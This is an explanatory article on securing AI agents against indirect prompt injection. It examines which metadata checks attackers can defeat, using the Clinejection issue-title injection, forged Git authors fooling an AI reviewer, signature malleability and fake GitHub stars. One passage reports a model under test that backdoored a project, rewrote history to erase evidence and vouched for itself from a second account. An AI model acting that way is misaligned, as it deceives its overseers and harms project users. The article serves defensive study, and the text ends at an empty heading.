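# How far checks on AI agents can rely on metadata that attackers can influence

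## Why check an agent's actions against metadata

An AI agent is a language model that a program has connected to tools. The model receives a task as text and writes a request, for example to open a file. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model, which writes its next request. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) lists shell commands, files, web requests and the interfaces of outside services as the usual tools. Software projects use such agents to sort bug reports and review code, and companies use them to handle email, so the agents read text from people their owners have never met.

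Prompt injection is text that somebody places in material an agent reads so that the agent acts against its user's intention. In the indirect form, the attacker has no access to the agent. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV to approve it for interview. This works because the recruiter's screening model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, including the CV, and nothing inside the model reliably separates the recruiter's instructions from the applicant's. Developers have trained models to rank instructions above data and have put filters in front of the models, but the attacks continue. In July 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different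 ways within ten days.

One proposed defence runs checks on an item's structural metadata rather than its content. Structural metadata is data about an item other than its text: who wrote it, when, and with which label, signature or build record. Content is the free text, including titles, branch names and any other field that an outsider fills in. A check is a rule, run by code or by a model, that decides whether the agent may read an item or carry out an action. Attackers can influence much of the metadata too, so the defence is only as reliable as the field it uses.

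### The confused deputy

Such checks address a weakness that is older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Users of its compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write there. One user learned the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory, and told the compiler to send the debugging output to it. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

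The user could not have changed that file directly, but the compiler could. According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to keep them apart. Hardy considers having the compiler inspect the file name but rejects each version of this check, because users have good reasons to write into other directories, some even into the system directory, and a list of forbidden names would need a new entry for every new sensitive file. Hardy prefers a capability, which is a reference that both identifies one file and carries the right to write to it. The compiler would then use the user's own reference for the user's output, and nobody would need to examine file names.

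An agent that sorts bug reports is in the compiler's position. It holds its owner's permissions and works on text from strangers, who, in the terms of *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), have no legitimate authority to direct it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) concludes that filtering malicious text without limiting the agent's authority treats only the symptom. One large difference from 1988 is that engineers could repair the compiler, whereas David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks it may never be fully fixable. The post therefore recommends deterministic safeguards on what the system can do. It also passes on the rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. Applying the rule first requires finding out which party wrote the text, which is a question about metadata.

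### Clinejection

The argument became concrete with a case on GitHub, where many software projects keep their code in repositories. Anyone with an account can usually open an issue in a public repository. An issue is a bug report or request with a title and a body. Projects can also define workflows, which are automated jobs that GitHub runs when something happens, such as when someone opens an issue.

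Cline is an open-source AI coding assistant with about five million installs. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow that ran Anthropic's model Claude on every new issue to give whoever reported it a first response. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) describes the workflow's flaws. One setting let any GitHub account start the workflow, another let Claude run shell commands and write files, and the workflow pasted the issue's title directly into Claude's instructions.

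Khan wrote an issue title that looked like an error notice and contained an instruction for the agent to install a helper package before continuing. Installing a package can run its author's code before the model has a chance to inspect it. In a copy of Cline's repository, the model complied in every attempt. A stranger could therefore run code inside one of Cline's workflows by opening an issue.

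The triage job held little worth stealing except the key used to pay for Claude. But it shared a cache, where jobs keep downloaded components to save time, with the project's other workflows. An attacker inside the triage job could push out the legitimate entries and replace them with altered ones. The job that published Cline's nightly test version would later load the altered entries, and that job held publishing credentials. The two marketplaces for editor extensions tie such credentials to the publisher, and npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, ties them to the package. Because the nightly and main versions shared a publisher and a package, the nightly credentials could also publish the main product.

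Khan reported all this on 1 January 2026, tried several more times to reach the company, and published on 9 February. Cline removed the bot workflows the same day and began replacing its credentials, but somebody deleted the wrong npm token. On 17 February an unknown person used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The release added one instruction, which installed OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source agent, on the user's machine. The release stayed up for about eight hours, according to OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026). The advisory rates the severity as low because OpenClaw is not malicious, but the attacker could have used the same token to publish something much worse.

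Nobody has shown that the thief got in through an issue title. Khan demonstrated the injection in a copy and found signs of cache poisoning in Cline's nightly runs between 31 January and 3 February. Khan called the triage bot "the most obvious path", but the link to the February release is still a presumption, which many retellings don't mention.

### The proposal: "validate the metadata"

*The Content Is the Attack Surface* (2026) opens with Clinejection and draws a general rule from it. It is one commentator's essay and includes no experiment of its own. It also gives eight hours as the time between the issue title and the malicious code, but that is how long the package stayed available. The rule still deserves attention because it is the purest form of an idea that more careful designs share.

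Under this proposal, the model may read everything. It may summarise an issue, classify it and suggest what to do. A validation layer of ordinary code then checks the suggestion using only metadata: the issue number, the author's ID, labels, timestamps, linked pull requests (proposed code changes) and the results of automated tests. If the suggestion is to close an issue as a duplicate, the code looks for a structurally matching issue. If it is to start a build, the code looks up the commit, the saved version of the project that the build would use. For an email assistant, the code would check the sender and the thread. The essay calls metadata "the ground truth" on the grounds that deterministic systems such as GitHub's servers produce it without a language model, so injected text cannot forge it.

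The essay supports this with an analogy to SQL, the language programs use to query databases. A careless program builds its query by inserting a user's input directly into a string, so a user who types SQL into a form can make the database execute it. A parameterised query fixes the structure first and passes the input separately as a value, so the database never runs the input as a command. The essay argues for the same separation in agents and lists related ideas going back to the separate instruction and data memories of the 1940s.

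Comparing a metadata check to a parameterised query overstates the protection the check gives. A parameterised query works because the database engine distinguishes commands from values, and David C argues that a language model has no such distinction to enforce. A metadata check does not add one. The model still reads the hostile title and composes its action under that influence, and the check only refuses some actions afterwards. If the rule permits the bot to label issues, an attacker can still choose the label. The essay's proposal is closer to a permission system that limits what an unreliable model can do, which is worth having and is what David C recommends.

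The argument about forgery has a narrower but more important flaw. An attacker can influence some of the values a check uses, even though no sentence in an issue can change the account ID that GitHub has stored for its author. Two of the essay's own examples show this. To detect duplicates, the essay suggests comparing hashes of stack traces, the lists of function calls that a crashing program prints. Code computes the hash deterministically, but from a log that the reporter pasted in, so a reporter who wants a match can paste the log from another issue. For builds, the first test is whether the commit exists. The package in Khan's demonstration came from a commit in a fork, a copy of the project under another account. GitHub allows people to address such a commit under the original project's name, so it would pass this test. Rejecting it would be left entirely to the "structural integrity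 checks" that the essay also asks for but does not describe.

Cline also had a simpler remedy than a metadata check. Khan's first recommendation was to take the shell and the writing tools away from the triage bot, which doesn't require knowing who wrote the bot's input. Metadata checks are useful when an agent must sometimes do something powerful for some people but never for others.

### Some terms from security

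*Authentication* establishes which account is making a request, and *authorisation* determines what that account may do. GitHub authenticated everyone who opened an issue at Cline, and Cline's setting authorised all of them to start the bot, including people Cline didn't know.

A *hash* is a short value that a program computes from a piece of data. If one byte of the data changes, so does the hash, and with a modern hash function nobody can in practice construct different data with the same hash. A hash therefore identifies only the data it was computed from. Cline's nightly job looked up its cached components under a key that contained a hash of the project's dependency list. According to a comment in the workflow, the job would reuse the components only if the list matched exactly. But an attacker would replace the components themselves, which the key did not cover, so the list would still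 have matched during an attack.

Unlike a hash alone, a *digital signature* ties data to a person or machine that holds a private key. The signer uses this key to compute the signature from the data, and anyone can verify the result with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this data, but not that the signer had read it or that the key hasn't been stolen. Security engineers call a signed statement about an artefact, such as which workflow built a package, an attestation.

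Anyone who holds an ordinary publishing token can use it until it expires or somebody revokes it, so Cline's stolen token still worked eight days after its supposed replacement. A *short-lived identity token*, which GitHub issues under the OpenID Connect (OIDC) standard, belongs to a single run of a workflow. GitHub signs a statement of which repository and workflow is running, the registry verifies it and permits the upload, and the token expires soon after. Cline moved its npm publishing to this method after the incident. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), said that maintainers should also switch off the old tokens and that users should notice when a package's attestations suddenly disappear.

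The last idea concerns *time of check and time of use*. Somebody can change an item after a program checks it but before the program acts on it. Suppose a maintainer approves a harmless comment for the agent to read. The commenter then edits the comment, and the agent reads the new text under the old approval. The usual remedy is to store a hash of the approved text and compare it with a hash of the text the agent is about to use.

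### Five questions for any field

Whether a check can rest on a given field depends on the answers to five questions:

1. Who can write it?
2. Who vouches for it?
3. Is it bound to this object and this event?
4. Does what it proves justify this action?
5. Does code read it, or a model?

A comment on a GitHub issue might ask the project's agent to start a release. According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for issue comments*, the sender supplies only the text. GitHub returns the comment with a numeric account ID, a login name, the times it was created and last updated, and an "author association", which is GitHub's record of how the account relates to the repository.

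The account ID is the most reliable field to check. GitHub records it when a logged-in account posts, and the number stays with the account. Anyone can get an ID by registering, but to get the maintainer's, an attacker has to take over the maintainer's account or find software that posts on the maintainer's behalf. The login name is less reliable. Under the rules in GitHub's *Username changes*, anyone can claim an old name once its owner has switched to another, so a list of trusted names can end up admitting a stranger.

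GitHub also computes the author association, so commenters can't type it in. The fourth question causes the trouble here, because the association accurately describes a relationship but doesn't show what the account is permitted to do. In the definitions GitHub publishes for developers, "Contributor" means that the author has previously committed to the repository, and one accepted spelling correction is enough. "Member" means that the author belongs to the organisation that owns the repository, but an organisation can set its members' default access to none. "Collaborator" means that someone invited the account, perhaps only to the triage role, which GitHub's *Delegate responsibilities with expanded repository permissions* describes as a way to manage issues without write access to the code. A check that guards a release should instead look up the account's current permission on GitHub.

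The times come from GitHub's clock, and the creation time reliably shows when a comment was posted, but its current text may have been written later. GitHub's *Managing disruptive comments* explains that anyone with write access to the repository can edit another person's comment. The edit history shows who made each edit and when, but the record that a program receives through the interface above identifies only the original author. A check that reads the author's ID and trusts the current text may therefore attribute someone else's words to that author. The check can at least compare the creation and update times and refuse any comment that has changed since posting.

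Labels belong to the issue rather than the comment, and a comment can arrive long after a label was applied. Applying a label by hand requires triage access, according to GitHub's *Managing labels*, but a project can also attach preset labels to a form for new issues, and GitHub's *Syntax for issue forms* says that these are added automatically. An outsider can therefore cause the label "bug" to appear by filling in the bug form. If the agent's rule is "act on issues with this label", the label's presence does not prove that a person chose to apply it. Checking the labelling event and the account behind it would still provide no information about the comment.

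A bad answer to the fifth question can undo good answers to the other four. When code fetches the account ID from GitHub and compares it with a list, the comment's text cannot affect the comparison. If a model makes the comparison instead, the ID reaches it as text in the same stream as the comment, and a commenter can write lines that look like GitHub's own. Researchers have steered agents with a maintainer comment forged in this way. Cline's workflow gave its bot the author's name on the line below the title, where the model could read both.

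## Git commits: names and dates anyone can type, and what a signature adds

When a logged-in user comments on a GitHub issue, GitHub's servers record which account posted the comment and when, so this metadata is *server-recorded*. Git, the program most software projects use to keep the history of their files, runs on the developer's own computer and puts a name, an email address and a date in each commit before it reaches GitHub. These values are *client-supplied*, meaning that the sender's software fills them in and the platform stores them without verifying them. GitHub's pages show both kinds of metadata in much the same way, with a username and a picture, and an agent that reviews code or searches a project's history has to work with both.

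### What a commit contains

A commit is a few lines of text. This one is invented, with its hashes shortened:

```
tree 8d41c0...
parent 27fe93...
author Ana Ruiz <ana@example.org> 1767254400 +0000
committer Ana Ruiz <ana@example.org> 1767254400 +0000

Fix crash when the file is empty
```

The tree line holds a hash identifying all the project's files at that moment, and the parent line holds the hash of the commit before it. The author wrote the change, and the committer, usually the same person, added it to the history. The author and committer lines both end with a time, in seconds since the start of 1970, and a time zone. Here the time is eight in the morning on 1 January 2026. The message comes after the blank line. The raw examples in *Forging signed commits on GitHub* show that a signed commit has one more field, which holds a signature over all the other lines.

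Ana's computer produced every line of the commit, but some lines are much harder to fake than others. Anyone with the files can recompute the tree hash, anyone with the previous commit can recompute the parent hash, and anyone with Ana's public key can verify a signature. The names, addresses, dates and message can't be recomputed from other data. Git copies the name and address from settings where the user can type anything, and it accepts any date, past or future.

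Git lets a committer name someone else as a commit's author because the two are often different people. Linux kernel developers discuss changes by email and only a few of them can commit, so the committer often records somebody else's work. *Attributing Open-Source Contributions is Critical but Difficult* (Holtgrave, Friedrich and colleagues) describes this arrangement and adds a third role, the pusher, whose account uploads the commit to GitHub. GitHub authenticates the pusher and checks that the account may write to the repository, but the commit has no field for the pusher.

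GitHub looks up the typed email address and, if an account is registered with it, displays the commit as that account's work. *GitHub Commit Autopsy*, by ramimac, examines an impostor commit that carries the name and email address of Guillermo Rauch, the chief executive of the software company Vercel. When a program requests the commit's details from GitHub, the response includes Rauch's login and numeric account ID, because GitHub matched the email address to his account.

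Comparing an account ID with a list of trusted accounts is the right check for a comment, because the ID identifies the account that posted it. It is easy to make the mistake of using the same check for commits. The account ID on a commit identifies the account linked to whatever email address the committer typed, so a program that relies on this check will accept the forged commit.

### A genuine hash under the wrong project

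Git identifies a commit by the hash of its text. Since that text includes the hash of the commit's file tree and the hash of its parent commit, the commit's hash fixes every file and all the earlier history. Changing one letter in a three-year-old version of a file would change the hash of every commit since. A workflow that fetches a commit by its full hash therefore gets exactly that commit's files or an error.

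However, none of the lines names a repository. GitHub lets a project and its forks share stored objects, and it displays a fork's commit at a web address that begins with the original project's name. The Rauch commit appears this way under `actions/checkout`, a GitHub component that workflows use to download a project's code. Its message imitates a bug fix and cites a pull request number, but nobody merged the commit into `actions/checkout`. According to ramimac, although the hash can't be forged, it doesn't prove the commit belongs to the repository.

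Khan's package for the Cline demonstration came from a fork in the same way, so a check has to confirm both that a commit exists and that it is part of one of the project's own branches (its named lines of development) or release tags. Only accounts with write access can put a commit there.

### A reviewer that trusted a name

In April 2026 the company Manifold Security showed that a forged Git author field can fool an AI reviewer. It built a workflow in which Claude reviewed proposed changes, with a rule to automatically approve requests from "recognized industry legends". The researchers then submitted malicious code under a trusted developer's name and email. Claude approved it without establishing who had sent it, according to SC Media's *AI code reviewer fooled by spoofed developer identity*, which summarises reporting by The Register.

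The set-up made this easy because the rule treated a famous author as sufficient reason to approve. The test therefore doesn't show what Claude would do if it were told to judge only whether the code was safe. One demonstration also gives no success rate. A few lines of ordinary code with the same rule would have approved the change too, because they would have read the same forged field. Manifold would probably respond with its point that a human reviewer might question an unusual change from a well-known developer, whereas a forged identity can fool a model repeatedly.

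Checking the account that opened the pull request instead of the commit's author would have stopped this forgery. The rule would still have been flawed, because a trusted developer can make mistakes or lose control of an account.

There is some evidence that the problem extends beyond rules as trusting as Manifold's. Spinellis (2026) has announced a paper, *When AI Agrees Too Much*, for the 2027 International Conference on Software Engineering. It describes an attack in which adversaries attach "bias-inducing metadata" to malicious pull requests to reintroduce known vulnerabilities into projects that use automated review.

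### Shai-Hulud and the backdated commits

Attackers have forged commit fields on a large scale in Shai-Hulud, a worm that steals developers' credentials and uses them to spread through packages and repositories. The security company Aikido found an early example from November 2025, a commit that appeared to come from GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for running workflows. The attackers had probably made it on their own fork.

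A later strain, Miasma, routinely forges commit metadata. Deep Specter's *Riding the Sandworm*, a report by a threat intelligence group, explains why the older strain doesn't. That strain creates throwaway repositories, which have no history to blend into, so it leaves the real dates in place. Miasma uses a maintainer's stolen access token to insert a malicious script into an existing repository. It names a real maintainer as the author and copies the exact timestamp of the newest commit, so in a project that nobody has touched for years, the malicious commit looks years old. If the newest commit merged a pull request, Miasma also copies the text of the merge message.

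Deep Specter measured 1,311 of these commits against the times at which GitHub had received them:

| Property of the malicious commits | Share |
|---|---|
| No signature | 93% |
| Backdated | 75% |
| Author differs from the account that pushed | 58% |
| Message asks GitHub to skip automated tests | 54% |
| Dated in the future | 0% |

The median backdated commit had a date about 2.8 years too early, and the most extreme had one about 12.6 years too early. An agent told to inspect everything committed in the past month would have skipped most of them. Git's date filter has the same weakness, because it selects commits by the forged date.

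*The Content Is the Attack Surface* counts automated test results among the metadata that an attacker can't forge, and GitHub does produce those results itself. But the attacker writes the commit message, and a phrase in it can stop the tests from running. A check that looks for failed tests will then find none, so it has to require a test that ran on this commit and passed.

Deep Specter reported both problems through GitHub's bug disclosure programme, and GitHub closed both reports as ineligible. According to The Record's *GitHub dismissed security reports on flaws now exploited by supply-chain worm*, GitHub answered that commit timestamps are client-supplied by design and that the real security problem was the stolen credentials. It also said that Git itself allows arbitrary author names and that the programme's rules already exclude reports of author impersonation. GitHub recommended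 signing commits and switching on vigilant mode, an account setting that flags unsigned commits made in the account holder's name. The developers whose identities the worm had forged had neither signed their commits nor switched on vigilant mode.

GitHub is right about how Git works, and it has a fair argument against crediting every commit to its pusher, because that would erase the real authors whenever a maintainer uploads other people's work. GitHub already records which account pushed each commit and publishes this through its Events interface, but doesn't show it on the commit page that reviewers read. Deep Specter asked for a smaller change, which was to make this record more visible, and GitHub called that a feature request.

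The push record is the better field for a check, whoever is right about the page design. One of its two limits is that it doesn't stay public for long. The Record reports that it leaves public view after about 90 days, and Holtgrave and colleagues also ran into a cap of 300 events per project, which a busy repository can reach much sooner. Deep Specter got its push times from GH Archive, a public collection of past GitHub events. A project that wants to check pushers later should record who pushed at the time of each push.

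The other limit of push records is that an attacker can push with a stolen token. In the Miasma cases, GitHub correctly recorded the pushing account, but that account belonged to a victim. Comparing author and pusher would have raised no alarm for the 42% of commits where they matched. The push record shows whose credentials someone used, so a check can't treat it as proof of who pushed the commit.

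The forger may also be an AI agent that can write the history others will use to judge it. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) describes a model under test that rewrote a branch's history to remove evidence against it and then vouched for its own code from a second account.

### Honest projects look suspicious too

A study by Holtgrave and colleagues, from the 2025 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS), shows why most projects couldn't practically defend themselves by rejecting every commit whose author isn't its pusher. The researchers selected 50,328 GitHub projects, each with at least five other packages depending on it, and collected almost 26 million commits. They needed GitHub's event record to identify who had pushed each commit, and the record's limits reduced the sample to 7,546 repositories and 437,211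 commits from April to July 2024.

Author, committer and pusher were the same account in only 30.1% of those commits. The strict rule would have blocked the other 70% or so, many of which had innocent reasons for the mismatch. At the software company JetBrains, a bot pushes the staff's work to one large project. Drupal's repository on GitHub is a mirror, so a single account uploads everyone's commits. Miasma's forged commits blend in easily with legitimate ones like these.

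The study's best-known figure comes from the same measurement. In 85.9% of the 7,546 repositories with push data (out of 50,328 in total), at least one push came from an account that was neither the commit's author nor its committer. This is an upper bound on the share of projects whose workflows attackers can abuse, though the abstract presents it as the share itself. It is an upper bound because an attacker still needs write access or a maintainer who accepts the pull request.

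Holtgrave and colleagues demonstrate three ways to exploit the author field. An attacker can put a trusted contributor's name on a malicious commit, as Miasma does. An attacker can also fill a new repository with commits in famous developers' names to make it look respectable. In the third, less familiar method, which the researchers call contribution hijacking, the attacker takes credit for honest work that somebody else did years ago.

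One attack relies on old commits whose email addresses belong to no GitHub account. GitHub lets users add such an address to their own account and credits them with its commits before they have proved they own it. GitHub emails the address, but the message tells anyone who didn't make the request to ignore it. The attacker then appears as a contributor to a project they have never worked on. Sharma, Kancherla and colleagues (2025) also observed this behaviour in *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub*, and note that the real owner then can't add the address without help from GitHub's support staff.

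About three million commits in the NDSS sample had no linked account. The researchers put the number of claimable addresses at 573,043, which seems too high because it is also their count of all correctly formatted addresses in the data, and 71% of committer addresses already belonged to an account. The true number is probably still large. The team also analysed 55 pieces of online security advice and found warnings about forged authors in 30, but no mention of hijacked contributions in any.

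Some email addresses in the sample were at domains that were no longer registered, 4,107 domains in all. An attacker who buys one of these domains can receive its mail, verify the old addresses and add a signing key. The attacker's new commits under a former contributor's address would then carry valid signatures.

### What the "Verified" badge proves

GitHub puts a green "Verified" badge on a commit when the signature is valid, the key is registered to an account, and the committer's email address is verified on that account. The badge shows that someone with the private key signed this exact commit, including its files, parent and message. To get the badge on a commit that lists Ana as committer, an attacker needs Ana's key, Ana's account, or a mistake by GitHub.

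GitHub's "Verified" badge concerns the committer, who may not be the author. An attacker can name their own account as committer, name Ana as author and sign with their own key. Sharma and colleagues explain that GitHub shows this commit as "Verified" unless Ana has vigilant mode switched on, in which case the badge reads "Partially verified". The signer can also type any date, though the signature prevents others from altering it afterwards.

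GitHub also keeps the verification result permanently. The badge stays even if the owner later revokes the key because someone stole it, so the badge on an old commit doesn't show whether the key is still trustworthy. A project that needs to know can verify the signature itself against its own list of currently accepted keys.

When someone edits a file on GitHub's website, GitHub creates the commit, names the user as author and signs it with its own key. Almost three quarters of the signed commits in the NDSS sample were signed this way. GitHub's signature can be better evidence than a developer's, because GitHub knows which account was logged in. But its reliability depends on the software that decides what GitHub signs.

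*Forging signed commits on GitHub* describes a flaw, found in April 2023, that let a user of Codespaces, GitHub's online development environment, get commits signed in other people's names. An internal service checked that the author line in the commit's raw text named the logged-in user, but it recognised only author lines that contained a name. The researcher submitted a commit with two author lines, the first with the victim's email address and an empty name, and the second with the researcher's own details. The service skipped the first line and approved the second. Git uses the first author line and ignores any others, so it attributed the signed commit to the victim.

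The result was a validly signed commit that GitHub attributed to its mascot's account and dated to the last day of 2029. The attack worked without breaking any cryptography, because one program checked a line that another program didn't use. GitHub at first closed the report, then reopened it, fixed the fault in June 2023 and paid $10,000.

Most commits have no signature to check. Holtgrave and colleagues found signatures on 15.7% of the commits they sampled, and on only 5.0% after excluding those that GitHub had signed. In 72.1% of projects, nobody had ever signed a commit, and 95.4% of committers had never signed one. These totals include many years of old commits, but about half of the commits from 2023 were also unsigned. Sharma and colleagues examined 60 popular repositories, excluding bots and website edits, and counted about 10% of commits as verified. The share was 28.35% in security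 projects and 2.55% in machine learning projects.

For this reason, a missing signature usually means nothing. Deep Specter sensibly treats it as a warning sign only when the maintainer normally signs. A project can also set GitHub to refuse unsigned commits on a branch, so that a check can rely on every new commit there having a signature. This takes some preparation, because GitHub could validate only 82% of the signatures that users had made with PGP, the most common method in the NDSS sample, mostly because the signers had never uploaded their keys.

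### One signed commit, two hashes

*Git Hash Chain Malleability* (Ginesin, July 2026) showed that an attacker without the signer's key can turn a signed commit into a second one with the same files, author, date and message, a valid signature and a different hash. GitHub marks both as "Verified". This contradicts what developers generally assume, that a signed commit has exactly one hash.

ECDSA is a signature scheme based on points on a curve. Each signature is a pair of numbers, (r, s), and the arithmetic wraps round at a fixed number n, as a clock's does at twelve. If (r, s) is a valid signature, so is (r, n − s).

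A small example with n = 19 shows why this works, although real curves use an n of nearly eighty digits or more. The example uses the curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2, with coordinates that wrap round at 17, and the starting point G = (5, 1). Adding G to itself repeatedly gives the points 2G, 3G and so on, reaching zero at 19G. Because 9 and 10 add up to 19, the points 9G = (7, 6) and 10G = (7, 11) are mirror images and have the same first coordinate.

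Suppose the signer's public key is the point Q = 7G, the hash of the signed text is 4, and the signature is (7, 11). A verifier divides the hash by s and r by s, multiplies G by the first result and Q by the second, and adds the two points. It accepts the signature if the first coordinate of the sum equals r. The attacker replaces s = 11 with 19 − 11 = 8:

| Step | Original signature (7, 11) | Altered signature (7, 8) |
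|---|---|---|
| Dividing by s means multiplying by | 7, since 11 × 7 = 77 = 4 × 19 + 1 | 12, since 8 × 12 = 96 = 5 × 19 + 1 |
| Hash divided by s | 4 × 7 = 28, which wraps to 9 | 4 × 12 = 48, which wraps to 10 |
| r divided by s | 7 × 7 = 49, which wraps to 11 | 7 × 12 = 84, which wraps to 8 |
| Sum of the points | 9G + 11Q = 86G = 10G | 10G + 8Q = 66G = 9G |
| Coordinates | (7, 11) | (7, 6) |
| First coordinate equals r = 7 | Yes | Yes |

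The verifier can add these points without knowing the private key, which is the 7 in Q = 7G. The attacker didn't need the key either, because subtracting s from n was enough.

A second valid signature on the same text matters in Git because the commit's hash covers the signature, though in most settings it would be harmless. The signer signs the commit without its signature field, and Git then inserts the signature and hashes the whole text. Changing 11 to 8 in the signature therefore gives the commit a new hash without changing the signed text.

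Ginesin found related tricks for the other kinds of signature he tested. With RSA and EdDSA keys, an attacker can add a meaningless entry to an unsigned part of the signature's packaging. With S/MIME certificates, the attacker can write a length in a longer form than the standard allows. A strict verifier on the user's machine rejects the S/MIME version, but GitHub accepts all the altered signatures.

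The practical damage is to systems that identify a commit only by its hash. If a security team blocks a malicious commit by its hash, the attacker can upload the twin, which has the same files and the original signer's valid signature, and the blocklist won't match it. Such lists were already weak, since an attacker who can make new commits can get a new hash by changing one character in a file. Ginesin shows that the attacker can also keep somebody else's signature while changing the hash. Records of reviewed commits have a similar problem, because the same content can reappear under an unknown hash.

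Pinning a dependency to its full original hash still retrieves the original commit, because the attacker can't put different files behind that hash. To do harm with a twin, the attacker must publish it, for example in a fork or a mirror, and persuade someone to use it. The method also doesn't extend to a whole signed history. Each later commit contains its parent's hash, so replacing an early commit changes all the later ones and invalidates their signatures.

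The remedy is to accept only one way of writing each signature. Bitcoin had the same problem with ECDSA years ago and settled on the smaller of the two possible values of s. In the toy example, that would mean accepting 8 and rejecting 11. According to The Hacker News, Ginesin told Git's developers in January 2026 and GitHub in March, and neither had fixed the problem when the paper came out. Until they do, a check for previously seen content can compare tree hashes, which don't depend on the signature.

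Ginesin's method never produces a valid signature on text that the key's owner didn't sign. That guarantee depends on the mathematics behind the signatures. In December 2026, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but it didn't name the algorithms.

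## Stars, forks and account history: reputation that can be manufactured

GitHub users can star a repository, which works like a public bookmark. GitHub displays how many stars and forks a project has and how long an account has existed. It records this information itself, so nobody can type in a false star count as they can type in a false commit author. But every star comes from an account, and anyone can open accounts or pay somebody who controls thousands. Even an accurate star count may therefore not indicate whether the software is safe.

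### A malicious repository that ChatGPT recommended

On 13 October 2026 the security company Island published an investigation of 88 GitHub repositories with faked stars, forks and commit histories (summarised in Neely, 2026, *Manufactured credibility meets AI-assisted discovery (Island)*). The campaign delivered a remote access trojan, which gives an attacker control of the victim's computer. The trojan arrived through npm dependencies, the further packages that npm downloads when someone installs a package. The attackers had kept the advertised software working, so a developer who tried it would have found nothing missing.

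Island's researchers picked one of the repositories, an unofficial integration for the online shop platform Shopify. They opened a fresh ChatGPT session without logging in and asked for the best options. ChatGPT listed the malicious repository among its top recommendations, and Google's AI Overview, the AI-written summary in its search results, also showed it.

Island can't say which signal caused the recommendation, or whether the attackers were trying to influence AI systems. Finding out would have required a comparison, such as testing the same repository without its fake stars. ChatGPT may have just matched the repository's description to the question. One repository out of 88 is also not enough to estimate a success rate. The test does show that both products suggested working malware despite their safeguards.

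Shen, Sood and Weitzel bought stars for a random set of repositories containing new Python packages and found no discernible effect on downloads, forks or any other sign of developers' interest. A language model may weigh stars differently from the people in that experiment. A check written in code certainly does, because if it requires 500 stars, the 500th always changes the outcome.

### Copied histories and invented downloads

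Attackers can copy a real project's commit history instead of inventing one. In *How I found 10,000 GitHub repositories distributing Trojan malware*, the developer Orchid (2026) describes searching Bing for one of their own projects and finding someone else's repository with the same name and description. It contained all of Orchid's commits and listed Orchid as a contributor. The only addition was a recent commit that put a link to a zip archive in the readme, the project's front page. Every few hours the attackers deleted this commit and pushed it again, so the project always looked recently updated. Orchid reported two such repositories, and GitHub removed them about six weeks later.

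The copied commits were Orchid's own work, and any signatures on them would have stayed valid, since a commit doesn't name its repository. A check that requires years of history from a real developer would accept the copy. GitHub's creation date for the repository is better evidence, since pushing old commits doesn't change it, but an attacker who takes over an old repository also gets its old creation date.

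Some of these fakes target agents. Island's *AgentBaiting* (July 2026) describes an earlier operation with about 7,600 malicious repositories. More than 800 of them posed as skills (sets of instructions that an agent loads) or MCP servers (which connect agents to tools). These appeared more than 600 times in public AI registries and catalogues. An agent that finds a tool both on GitHub and in a catalogue may count two recommendations, although the catalogue only repeats what is on GitHub.

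Download counts are even easier to inflate, because downloading a public npm package doesn't require an account. According to Reput.io's *Reputation Radar #12* (2026), the security company JFrog spent six months tracking an npm operation that had faked hundreds of millions of downloads.

Even an honestly popular package can install a malicious dependency. ReversingLabs, another security company, followed a campaign that kept its "bait" packages separate from its "payload" packages. Developers saw the bait, which had a reputation and contained little to object to, while the malicious code was in a dependency. When somebody reported the dependency and npm removed it, the attackers published a new version of the bait that pointed to a replacement, so they didn't have to rebuild the reputation. In terms of the third of the five questions, the reputation was bound to the wrong object, because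 it belonged to the bait and not to the dependency that contained the malicious code.

### How researchers count fake stars

The largest measurement of fake stars is in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He and colleagues, 2024). They searched GH Archive for two patterns. One is an account that stars a repository, does almost nothing else and then becomes inactive. The other is a group of accounts that star the same set of repositories within the same short periods, which real users rarely do by chance. Either pattern can also match legitimate users, such as students who all join GitHub for one course, so they kept only repositories where suspicious stars made up most of the stars in at least one month and a substantial share of the total.

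This left about six million suspected fake stars on 18,617 repositories, from around 301,000 accounts. At the peak in July 2024, roughly one in six repositories that gained at least 50 stars that month showed signs of a campaign. Most of the repositories were short-lived fronts for phishing or malware. By January 2025, over 90% of them had disappeared from GitHub, which supports the method, though a deleted repository doesn't prove that any particular star was bought. The method also misses sellers whose accounts behave like ordinary users, so the true number could be higher.

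These counts end in 2024, but the trade has continued. In early December 2026, *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a campaign that led Roblox players to password-stealing software. *Новый вредоносный репозиторий каждые 30 секунд* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the campaign added a new malicious repository every 30 seconds and used hundreds of thousands of stars as part of the deception.

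Simple ratios are a weaker test. index.vn's *Six million fake GitHub stars fuel startup funding fraud, study finds* gives the example of FreeDomain, a project with 157,000 stars but only 168 watchers, the users who ask for notifications about a project. Over 81% of the accounts that starred it had no followers. Those stars could still be genuine, because FreeDomain gives away internet domain names, and people who join GitHub to get one may well do nothing else there. Once a check relies on such a ratio, sellers of fake stars also have a reason to supply fake watchers and followers.

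### The price of passing a threshold

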